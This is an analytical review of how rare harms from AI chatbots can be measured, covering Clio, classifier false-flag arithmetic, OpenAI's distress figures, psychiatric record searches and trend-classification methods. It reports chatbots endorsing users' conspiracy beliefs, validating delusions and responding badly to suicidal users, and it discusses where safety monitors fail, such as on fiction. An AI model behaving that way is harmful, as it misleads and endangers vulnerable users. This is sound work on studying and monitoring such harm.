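1. A language model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers, and groups the closest ones.
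3. The software discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. Another check by a model removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. The software arranges the groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio recovered the topics with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

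Clio can find patterns that are invisible in any one conversation. For example, it found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic banned the accounts.

Unlike a spam network, a rare harm does not produce a large group of similar conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. A harm that occurs in one conversation per million would reach that minimum only in a sample of 50 million, even if Clio put every case in the same group. Analysing that sample would cost about $24,000 at the published price. The bigger obstacle is that Clio would probably put a few dangerous answers about bromide into a large group about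 diet, where nobody would notice them. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour.

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. These changes make small groups easier to find but are much more intrusive.

### Why most flags can be wrong

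Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a true case of some harm. A classifier catches 90 percent of the true cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other conversations. In a million conversations, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other conversations | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

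As with the disproportionality tests, most flags are wrong because true cases are rare. Here only one flag in 112 is correct. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

An analyst who simply counted flags would think the harm was 100 times as common as it is. The analyst can correct for this if the error rates are known:

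true share = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

The estimated share of conversations that are true cases is (1.0089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.01 percent, which is one in 10,000. But this estimate depends heavily on the false-flag rate. If that rate were actually 0.9 percent rather than 1 percent, the same number of flags would mean about 12 true cases per 10,000 conversations.

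Reading a sample of flagged conversations shows how many flags are correct. Missed cases are much harder to find, because they make up only about one in 99,000 unflagged conversations, and nobody can read enough of those conversations. Developers therefore tend to test classifiers on invented conversations or on ones they already know to be harmful, which may be easier to recognise than the cases the classifier misses.

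Running a second classifier on the flagged conversations would help. If it were just as accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first one's, it would keep 81 true cases and about 100 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct. It would also miss nine true cases that the first one caught. In practice the errors are probably related, since both classifiers could wrongly flag a short story about a suicidal character.

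Published tests suggest that fiction is a weak point for safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's classifiers with a Claude model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was. The classifiers flagged 60 percent of conversations in a group about writing extremely sexual and violent novels, and only 31 percent in a group of unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. They also flagged harmless conversations about CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Some of the unflagged conversations in the two fiction groups may have been harmless, so 40 and 69 percent are not exact miss rates, and newer classifiers are presumably better.

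Transluce, an independent evaluator, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. In August 2026 it reported that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle with creative writing and role-play about suicide. If classifiers are also less reliable on fiction, companies may miss harm in the conversations where their models are most likely to respond badly.

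Automated monitoring also misses technical failures, which should be easier to recognise than a delusion. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment:

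| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

With about 800 million weekly users at the time, 0.15 percent was about 1.2 million people a week. The total over a year could range from about 1.2 million, if the same people showed these signs every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

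The two columns also measure different things. One message is enough to count a user in the weekly figure, even if they send hundreds about other subjects. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The three groups overlap, so the rows can't be added together.

These figures measure distress among users, not harm that ChatGPT caused. They are still useful to outsiders, and Mengesha and colleagues drew on them to estimate the self-harm trend. OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates and warns that later ones may not be comparable because its definitions and methods will change.

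OpenAI also estimated that an update to its model had reduced undesirable responses about suicide and self-harm by 65 percent in real use. It did not publish the starting rate. A 65 percent reduction could be a fall from 10 percent to 3.5 percent or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent, and the first would leave ten times as many bad responses. The definition of a bad response is also uncertain, since the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

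ChatGPT has grown since then. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users, and in September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported more than a billion. If 0.15 percent of users still showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be about 1.5 million people a week. But the share may well have changed as new kinds of people started using ChatGPT.

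### Conversations that may distort beliefs and decisions

Company records can also reveal harms that users don't recognise. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, or in which users left moral judgments or important personal decisions to Claude. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a conversation often doesn't show whether the user was affected.

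A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". It rated the potential to distort a user's view of reality as severe in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude had told users that everyday events proved a conspiracy against them. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

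Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual distorted beliefs, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, in 0.048 percent of conversations. In another 0.018 percent, they found signs of actions that went against the user's own values. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later came back to say they regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice have no reason to tell the chatbot.

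The classifiers' errors could make these figures too high or too low. The first step missed just over 10 percent of the relevant conversations. In the second step, over 95 percent of ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but this test is lenient because it counts "severe" instead of "moderate" as agreement. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two thirds of the apparent cases of severe reality distortion would be false.

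The risk also varied by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development, which made up around 40 percent of use. The average could therefore fall because more programmers started using Claude, even if conversations about relationships were no safer. A company could avoid this problem by publishing rates for each subject.

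Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to other conversations. This is perhaps the best argument for searching company records, because a system that relies on complaints would miss users who liked a harmful answer.

The share of user-rated conversations with at least moderate potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released two new models around then, but Sharma and colleagues don't know whether the models caused the rise. The mix of people submitting ratings may also have changed.

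### Human reviewers and late warnings

Reviewers can quickly fall behind when a classifier produces many false flags. A hypothetical classifier that flagged 1% of 100 million daily conversations would produce about a million flags a day. If each flag took two minutes to review and reviewers read for six hours a day, the company would need about 5,600 reviewers.

The few people at OpenAI who searched through millions of ChatGPT messages could not keep up with the disturbing ones, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. One worker, Sarah, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living.

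OpenAI has said that when it detects users planning to harm others, a small trained team reviews the conversations and can ban the accounts. For self-harm, it has added ways to alert people close to the user. Parents can receive a warning if a teenager whose account is linked to theirs shows signs of serious distress. OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (May 2026) announced a similar option for adults, who can name a trusted contact. OpenAI may notify that person if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm.

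These alerts don't always work. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report of failures involving teenagers. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT that October.

Speed matters much less for measuring a harm than for preventing one. A reviewer who reads a flag a week late may be unable to help the user, but can still record whether it was a true case. To estimate how common a harm is, a company can have reviewers read a few thousand randomly chosen flags instead of all of them, so a shortage of reviewers doesn't justify having no estimate.

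### What the records leave out

A conversation rarely shows what happened to the user afterwards. If a user talks about suicide and never returns, the user may have died, recovered or switched to another chatbot, and the company's records would look the same in each case. Tamkin and colleagues list this as a fundamental limitation of Clio.

Some harms also develop over many conversations. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed a user who became slightly more isolated each month. In 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries" that carry information about risk from one conversation to the next. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. Similar summaries could help researchers study slow harms, but the company would also hold a lasting record of a user's worst moments.

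Published results may leave out whole groups of users. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers, so their figures would not cover a hospital's note-taking tool built on Claude. Clio doesn't support analysis by location, which protects privacy but means nobody can use it to find a local cluster of harms.

Open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, leave no central record of conversations. If people who want to avoid monitoring switch to these models, a company could see fewer harmful conversations even though the harm had only moved elsewhere.

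Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of simulated longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56 percent for Opus 4.1. But it did not say how many users its self-harm classifier flags. Outsiders can use these scores to compare the two models but not to estimate how many people received a bad response.

### Access for outsiders

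Some companies have given outsiders limited access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people talk to their chatbots about mental health, which Transluce used to make the simulated users in its tests more realistic. But simulations cannot measure how many real users were harmed, and companies can end such access at any time.

Researchers can avoid depending on companies by asking users to donate their conversations. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) used donations from an earlier survey of 303 adults who used the companion chatbots Character.AI and Replika. Of these adults, 167 agreed to donate, but 37 supplied only screenshots of fragments. After the researchers removed pure role-play, 114 conversations from 110 people remained. They found signs of emotional overreliance in 63.2 percent of these conversations and signs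 of harm, such as damage to the user's wellbeing or relationships, in 10.5 percent (12 conversations).

Donated conversations are good for studying what a harm looks like, especially when donors also answer a survey about their lives, but they are much less useful for estimating how common a rare harm is. If one conversation in 10,000 contained the harm, a collection of 114 would have about a 1 percent chance of including a case. Slow harms are also hard to study this way, since half of the 63 donors with usable dates had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less. People who are ashamed of their conversations may also be less willing to donate them.

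Giving outsiders the full records would avoid these problems but would expose people who never agreed to take part. OpenAI made this objection when the *New York Times*, which was suing it, demanded tens of millions of conversations, having earlier demanded 1.4 billion. OpenAI had an obvious interest in refusing, but the objection also applies to safety research, because most of the people whose conversations a researcher read would have no connection to the harm. Removing names isn't always enough, because people often reveal who they are in their conversations.

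Chatbot conversations are already less private than many users probably assume. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. A company that allows this for product development can't reasonably reject all safety research on privacy grounds. But letting more people read them would increase the risk of leaks, and users who knew about it might stop confiding in the chatbot or switch to one that nobody monitors.

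As a reasonable compromise, outside researchers could write the case definition, and the company could run the search and publish only the totals. The researchers could test the company's classifier on donated conversations they had labelled by hand, keeping some secret so the company could not tailor the classifier to them. Nguyen and colleagues found that open-weight models could detect 12 of 14 overreliance behaviours satisfactorily, so researchers could also develop a classifier on their own computers and give it to the company to run. They would still need many thousands of harmless conversations to get a precise enough estimate of a false-flag rate of 1 percent or less, and they would have to trust the company to search all of its records.

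## Surveys, health records and other active searches for cases

*Active surveillance* means searching a defined population or set of records for cases instead of waiting for reports. When a product makes a common event slightly more frequent, investigators have few other ways to detect the increase. Company records show who used a chatbot, and hospital and death records show who was injured or died.

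### A 1 percent rise in suicides

In the United States, 48,824 people died by suicide in 2024, or 14.4 per 100,000, according to CDC's *Suicide and Self-Harm Injury*. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) puts the share of adults who use chatbots at about 49 percent, or roughly 130 million people. If they die by suicide at the national rate, then even with a harmless product one would expect:

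130,000,000 × 14.4 / 100,000 ≈ 18,700 suicides a year

A 1 percent rise would add 187 deaths, and nothing would distinguish them from the other 18,700.

About 64 million adults use chatbots every day. At the national rate, about 9,200 of them would die by suicide each year, or 25 a day, for reasons unrelated to chatbots. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of 71 news articles, found only 36 distinct cases of psychiatric harm of any kind. Reporters could find 100 times as many suicides among daily users even if chatbots had not raised the total. There could also be 187 extra deaths without a single news story. People whom a chatbot talked out of suicide don't make the news either, so even proof that chatbots had caused 100 deaths would not show whether chatbots raise or lower the total number of suicides.

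The national total doesn't help either. The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention's *National suicide rate remains stable* reports that suicides fell by 492 between 2023 and 2024. That drop is more than twice the effect in the example. Provisional figures in *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) show a further fall of 35 in 2025. These declines don't show that chatbots are harmless, even though chatbot use grew quickly in those years. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* suggests that the 988 crisis line and distance from the pandemic may have contributed to recent declines, and either could hide a small rise from another cause.

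Comparing users with non-users would require very large groups. This table shows how many people investigators would have to follow in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a given rise, if the groups were otherwise identical. The last column uses CDC's figure of 616,000 emergency visits a year for self-harm.

| Rise in risk among users | People per group, counting suicides | People per group, counting emergency visits |
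|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 billion | 87 million |
| 20% | 3 million | 240,000 |
| 100% | 160,000 | 13,000 |

Nobody could detect a 1 percent rise in American suicides this way within a few years, however good the records. But the effect may be larger in some groups. If the whole rise came from users who account for one in 20 suicides, their risk would have risen by 20 percent. That group would have about 940 suicides a year, enough for a comparison if investigators can identify its members.

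### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx, which Merck launched in 1999, increased the risk of heart attacks. Many of its users were older people with arthritis, an age group in which heart attacks are already common. In one trial, people taking Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 for people taking a placebo. At those rates, a doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would see about one extra case every three years, alongside one that would have happened anyway. Neither case would have looked unusual enough to report, unlike the bowel obstructions after RotaShield.

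VIGOR, a trial that compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, provided an early warning. Twenty people taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four taking naproxen, although the article published in 2000 reported only 17 of the Vioxx cases. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so its results could not show whether Merck was right.

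APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial, tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Of 1,287 people on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its launch.

Health records also linked Vioxx to heart disease. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues studied 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente in California who had taken painkillers of this general type. Based on 8,143 cases of serious heart disease, the odds were 59 percent higher with Vioxx than with Celebrex, a similar drug. They estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases nationwide. Celebrex was a good comparison because people took both drugs for much the same complaints. APPROVe had only 72 events to analyse, but it assigned the drug at random, so its result did not depend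 on finding such a comparison.

### Sentinel and NEISS

In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system for finding such risks in health records. After a pilot, the FDA launched the full system, called Sentinel, in 2016. Insurers and hospital groups keep their own records but arrange them in a common format, with the same columns for diagnoses, prescriptions and dates. The FDA sends them all the same program. Each organisation runs it on its own computers and returns totals, such as the number of new users of a drug and how many of them had a heart attack. A coordinating centre then combines the totals.

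The pilot showed that a quick query can be useful but also misleading. After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. A query found that new users of dabigatran bled less often than new users of the older drug warfarin, so the reports probably reflected attention to a new product. But the query adjusted little for differences between the two groups of patients. Graham and colleagues later adjusted more carefully in a study of 134,000 elderly patients, and found that dabigatran users had far fewer bleeds in the skull but 28 percent more major bleeds in the stomach and gut than warfarin users.

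The Consumer Product Safety Commission runs the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which relies on a sample of about 100 hospitals. Coders there read emergency-department notes and record the injury, any consumer product involved and a short description. Each hospital represents others of similar size. If one represents 50 hospitals and treats three people hurt by electric scooters, those three count as 150 injured people in the national estimate.

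Sampling works poorly for rare harms. If a product sends 100 people a year to the country's roughly 5,000 emergency departments, a sample of 100 departments would include about two of them, and the commission treats an estimate based on fewer than 20 cases as unreliable. An extension of NEISS, run with CDC, covers injuries that involve no consumer product. Staff cuts at CDC in April 2025 reportedly ended data collection for some of its categories, including car crashes and harmful drug reactions.

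CDC has a much larger source of data on suicide attempts. For *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, it searched records from 3,184 facilities from 2021 to 2025, using a tested case definition that excludes self-harm without suicidal intent.

All three systems could provide outcome data for a study of chatbots, but none routinely records who used a chatbot. A Sentinel query can find everyone with a prescription for dabigatran because insurers pay for the drug. Insurers aren't billed for ChatGPT conversations, so their records don't show who used it.

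### Psychiatric records

Doctors sometimes mention chatbots in their notes. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark. The researchers looked through 10.7 million notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings suggested by ChatGPT. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read all 181 and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. Of these, eleven had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had an eating disorder. The notes also described 32 patients whose chatbot use might have helped them, such as those who used chatbots for company.

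About 0.2 percent of the Danish patients had a note that mentioned a chatbot. The American survey *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* found that 27.7 percent of adolescents and young adults who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health had asked a chatbot for advice on it. Of all respondents who had asked a chatbot for such advice, 63.3 percent had told nobody. The populations and periods differ, but the rates are more than a hundredfold apart, so most chatbot use almost certainly never reached the Danish notes.

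The Danish researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically ask patients about chatbots, so the 38 cases can't be turned into a rate. They also don't know how the patients would have fared without chatbots. The number of relevant notes rose over time, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff, the hospital equivalent of stimulated reporting.

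An American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), used a narrower case definition. The researchers searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and kept only those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI, which left 73. Chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis in 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot, and 17 had used one for something ordinary, such as finding recipes. Separating the first two groups matters because a person can believe that an AI is controlling them without ever having talked to one.

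Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had apparently worsened, 17 were having their first episode, compared with three of the 17 ordinary users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. That is plausible, but doctors may also search harder for a trigger when someone becomes psychotic for the first time.

Bergson and colleagues also report that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That period covers 57 percent of the study's months, so a constant rate would have produced about 16 cases in it. Growing use and awareness could explain the excess, and the study cannot establish whether GPT-4o contributed.

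The Vanderbilt study calculates a prevalence of 0.013 percent and says this converges with OpenAI's estimates of possible psychosis or mania among its users. The similarity means little because OpenAI counted users in a week and individual messages, while the hospital counted patients over more than three years. The hospital's denominator also includes patients without a psychotic disorder, who could not have qualified as cases.

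### Asking clinicians

Asking clinicians directly can uncover cases that they never wrote down. In April 2026 the American Psychological Association invited more than 22,000 psychologists to take a survey. The association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that, among respondents whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 36 percent said patients were becoming dependent on one and 15 percent said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. Sixty-eight percent had noticed patients feeling supported or validated.

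These are percentages of psychologists, not patients, so a psychologist with one deluded patient among 100 counts the same as one with ten. Only 1,242 people responded, a completion rate of 6.3 percent, and psychologists who had seen a striking case may have been more willing to answer. In the extreme case where no nonrespondent had seen delusions, the 15 percent would fall to about 1 percent.

Paraphrasing a survey question can also change what the answers seem to mean. The Society of Digital Psychiatry asked clinicians whether they had treated anyone whose beliefs or symptoms had been influenced by AI, and about a third of the 93 who answered said yes. In its summary, the society described them as having encountered someone who used AI for mental health purposes, which is a much weaker claim.

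A Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI (*Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, Becker's Behavioral Health). Some of them may also be among the 28 in Vanderbilt's records, so adding the two numbers could count the same patients twice.

Clinics could instead ask every patient. In *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, two clinicians in Nigeria did this with 28 people, and three said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after chatbot conversations in which they felt rejected. That rate is far higher than the Danish search found, but the sample is much too small to generalize from.

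### Asking the public

Surveys can reach people who never see a doctor, but many surveys about AI ask for opinions. In *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report that 36 percent of 3,488 American adults thought chatbots hurt people who used them for depression more than they helped, while 17 percent thought the opposite. Respondents were judging the effect on other people, so their answers do not show how many people were harmed.

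Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, and 2.2 percent said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes. That is about 350 people, enough for a rough estimate of how common the harm is. The estimate leaves out victims who don't know that such images of them exist.

Surveys of AI-enabled fraud are harder to interpret. In 2023 McAfee surveyed 7,000 people in seven countries and reported that about one in ten had experienced an AI voice-cloning scam, and that one in four had either experienced one or knew someone who had. The second figure is misleading because ten people may know the same victim. Victims also usually can't tell a cloned voice from a good impression on a bad phone line. McAfee has a commercial interest in the results because it sells protection against scams.

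Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys both for harms common enough to measure in the population, such as sexual deepfakes, and for harms too private to be reported. But surveys are poorly suited to private harms that are also rare. If one person in 10,000 had suffered a harm, a survey of 3,488 people would probably include no real cases. If one respondent in 200 ticked the wrong box, the survey would still record about 17 false cases.

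### Whether distress leads to chatbot use

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles and reports that problematic use is associated with symptoms of mental illness. But distress may itself lead people to use chatbots. Suppose 10 percent of people are severely depressed and have a suicide rate of 72 per 100,000, while everyone else has a rate of 8. The average is then 14.4, as in the United States. If 40 percent of the depressed people and 20 percent of the others use chatbots heavily, the suicide rate will be 19.6 among heavy users and 12.9 among everyone else. Heavy users would have a 52 percent higher suicide rate even if chatbots had no effect.

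Researchers can adjust for a recorded diagnosis of depression, but many depressed people have none. Comparing the same person before and after they began heavy chatbot use would account for lasting differences between people, but not for events such as a divorce that made someone both suicidal and eager to talk to one at night.

Random assignment would solve this problem. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Those who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but they chose how much to use it, so that finding has the same weakness as the surveys. The trial was also far too small to detect rare outcomes. At the national suicide rate, the chance of even one suicide among 981 people in four weeks is about 1 percent.

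AI companies could run much larger experiments when they update their products. For example, a company could give an update to 20 million randomly chosen American users four weeks before giving it to another 20 million. A health agency could match both lists to hospital records and return only the totals, much as Sentinel's partners do. At the national rate, each group would have about 2,800 emergency visits for self-harm during those four weeks, enough to detect a rise of about 8 percent. The company would need a lawful way to share the lists, and it would have to agree in advance when to stop the rollout.

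If a company refused, researchers could compare countries that received the update at different times. This would be weaker evidence, because a holiday or a celebrity's suicide could affect one country and not another. Hospital totals would also include non-users, which would dilute the effect. If a fifth of the population used the product, an 8 percent rise among users would raise the total by only 1.6 percent.

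Neither comparison would reveal a harm that both versions cause, or one that takes a year to develop. For slow harms, researchers could ask volunteers to share their chatbot histories and medical records over several years, then check whether heavy use usually began before the first signs of illness. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that include chat logs and for clinicians to routinely ask patients about AI. Clinicians would have to ask patients with and without psychosis the same question, because asking only those with psychosis would make chatbot use look more common among them than it is.

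## Estimating harm per use from incomplete sources

Companies and health agencies would have to cooperate to link chatbot use to hospital records. Without that cooperation, anyone checking whether a harm is becoming more common per use has to combine whatever figures are public. Two methods from 2026 do this with explicit rules. Mengesha and colleagues compare harm and exposure in two periods, usually two years. Abraham and colleagues correct a monthly series of incidents for known distortions, then have experts judge what phase the harm has reached.

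### From a question to a trajectory

Mengesha and colleagues begin with a "monitoring question", which specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. For example, how many crashes involving injury or property damage do self-driving cars have each year per million miles driven on US public roads? The question serves as a case definition and sets the denominator for the rate. It can be too narrow. A search for teenage suicides after chatbot use would find few full matches and many partial ones, such as adult suicides or suicide attempts, and the analyst might then broaden the question.

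The analyst next estimates harm and exposure separately for each period, using the best evidence available:

1. An authoritative source measures the quantity directly, as crash filings do.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources.
3. Experts give a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

News-based databases only supply a minimum for harm. The result is one of four trajectories:

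| Trajectory | Harm per use | Exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate urgently and perhaps regulate |
| Mitigating | Falling | Rising | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Rising | Falling | Protect the people who are still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Possibly nothing new |

If either trend is nearly flat (a change of less than about 5 percent) or too uncertain, the question is "unclassifiable". The labels describe direction, not size, so a "mitigating" harm can still injure more people every year.

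The self-driving question is one of the easier ones because companies must report crashes to NHTSA. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 crashes over an estimated 57 million miles in 2024 and 1,021 over an estimated 187 million miles in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. They give 91 percent of the weight to "mitigating".

That looks overconfident, because the 2025 mileage estimate depends on the share of all self-driving miles driven by Waymo, the largest operator. Two sources implied 49 and 68 percent, and Mengesha and colleagues used the average. If the share was 68 percent, the 2025 rate would be about 7.5. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in June 2025. If that removed 40 percent of reports in the second half of the year, and Waymo's share was 68 percent, the rate would have been about the same in both years.

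### Chatbots and self-harm

The main example asks about conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. No public source counts either kind of conversation, so Mengesha and colleagues build both estimates from partial sources:

1. They take ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide (140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025) and fill in the months between.
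2. They assume that 18 percent of these users are in the United States.
3. They scale the number up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, which fell to about 60 percent. This gives 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
4. They assume that 0.15 percent of users have a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's October 2025 figure for suicidal planning or intent among ChatGPT users.
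5. They multiply by the share of bad responses from ChatGPT's default model at the time.

These steps produce the estimated rise from 4 to 12 million relevant conversations. Splitting 2025 at the dates when the default model changed gives roughly this:

| Period | Relevant conversations | Assumed share of bad responses | Bad conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
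| January–July 2025 | 5.3 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.3 million | 8% | 0.3 million |

The rows for 2025 add up to 4 million bad conversations, so the harm rate fell from 0.60 to 0.33, and Mengesha and colleagues classify the harm as mitigating.

Yearly totals hide much of the change these inputs imply. Bad conversations would have risen from about 130,000 in January 2024 to about 640,000 in July 2025, then dropped back to about 130,000 in December. Someone who compared December 2024 with December 2025 would conclude that total harm had fallen. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike that reverses within a period.

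The weights are 59 percent for mitigating, 32 percent for unclassifiable and 10 percent for escalating. To get them, the analyst first assigns an uncertainty factor of 2 to the harm total and 1.5 to the exposure total. A factor of 2 means there is a 95 percent chance that the true figure lies between half and twice the estimate. A computer then draws many random sets of totals. With these inputs, the harm rate falls in about 82 percent of the draws and rises in about 14 percent, so the 59 percent weight for mitigating is not the chance that the harm rate fell.

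The formula reduces the classifiable share when the draws disagree. It subtracts 14 from 82, counts the resulting 68 percent as classifiable, and splits that share between mitigating and escalating in the ratio 82 to 14. The other 32 percent becomes unclassifiable. This is a defensible way to discourage overconfidence, but the chance of a fall under the stated assumptions is still 82 percent.

The uncertainty factors are rough judgments. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, even though Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a failure rate. If they had overestimated the number of users by a third, their harm and exposure totals would both be a third too high, and the harm rate would be unaffected. Their result is too cautious on this point, and accounting for the link between harm and exposure could raise the weight on mitigating to about 80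 percent.

### Changing one assumption

User growth cancels out of the harm rate, so the fall from 0.60 to 0.33 comes almost entirely from the assumed shares of bad responses. Those shares closely resemble OpenAI's published results from a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 77 percent of the time, and the October version did so 91 percent of the time. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to provoke bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

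The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore probably much too high. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, and the trend would be the same. If the failure rate in 2024 could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.5 to 60 percent, the top of the range would be more than 100 times the bottom, and the method's rule would require not estimating the total.

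The evidence for an improvement in autumn 2025 is better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two other self-harm tests of the same August and October models. Failures fell from 12.6 to 6.7 percent in one and from 19.5 to 11 percent in the other. Both reductions are a little under half, which is smaller than the assumed drop from 20 to 8 percent. They are in the same direction as the company's estimate that failures in real use fell by 65 percent. All of these figures come from OpenAI, which makes the models being tested.

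The 60 percent failure rate for GPT-4o, the default model until August 2025, is less certain. OpenAI reports that clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations found 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o. If the October model failed 8 percent of the time, GPT-4o would have failed about 17 percent of the time. That estimate is also uncertain, because the clinicians may have judged different conversations by a different standard, and it would make GPT-4o slightly better than the first GPT-5. Still, using 17 percent instead of 60 changes the result greatly.

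This table uses the published formula and uncertainty factors, and changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Bad conversations, 2024 and 2025 | Harm rate, 2024 and 2025 | Mitigating | Unclassifiable | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
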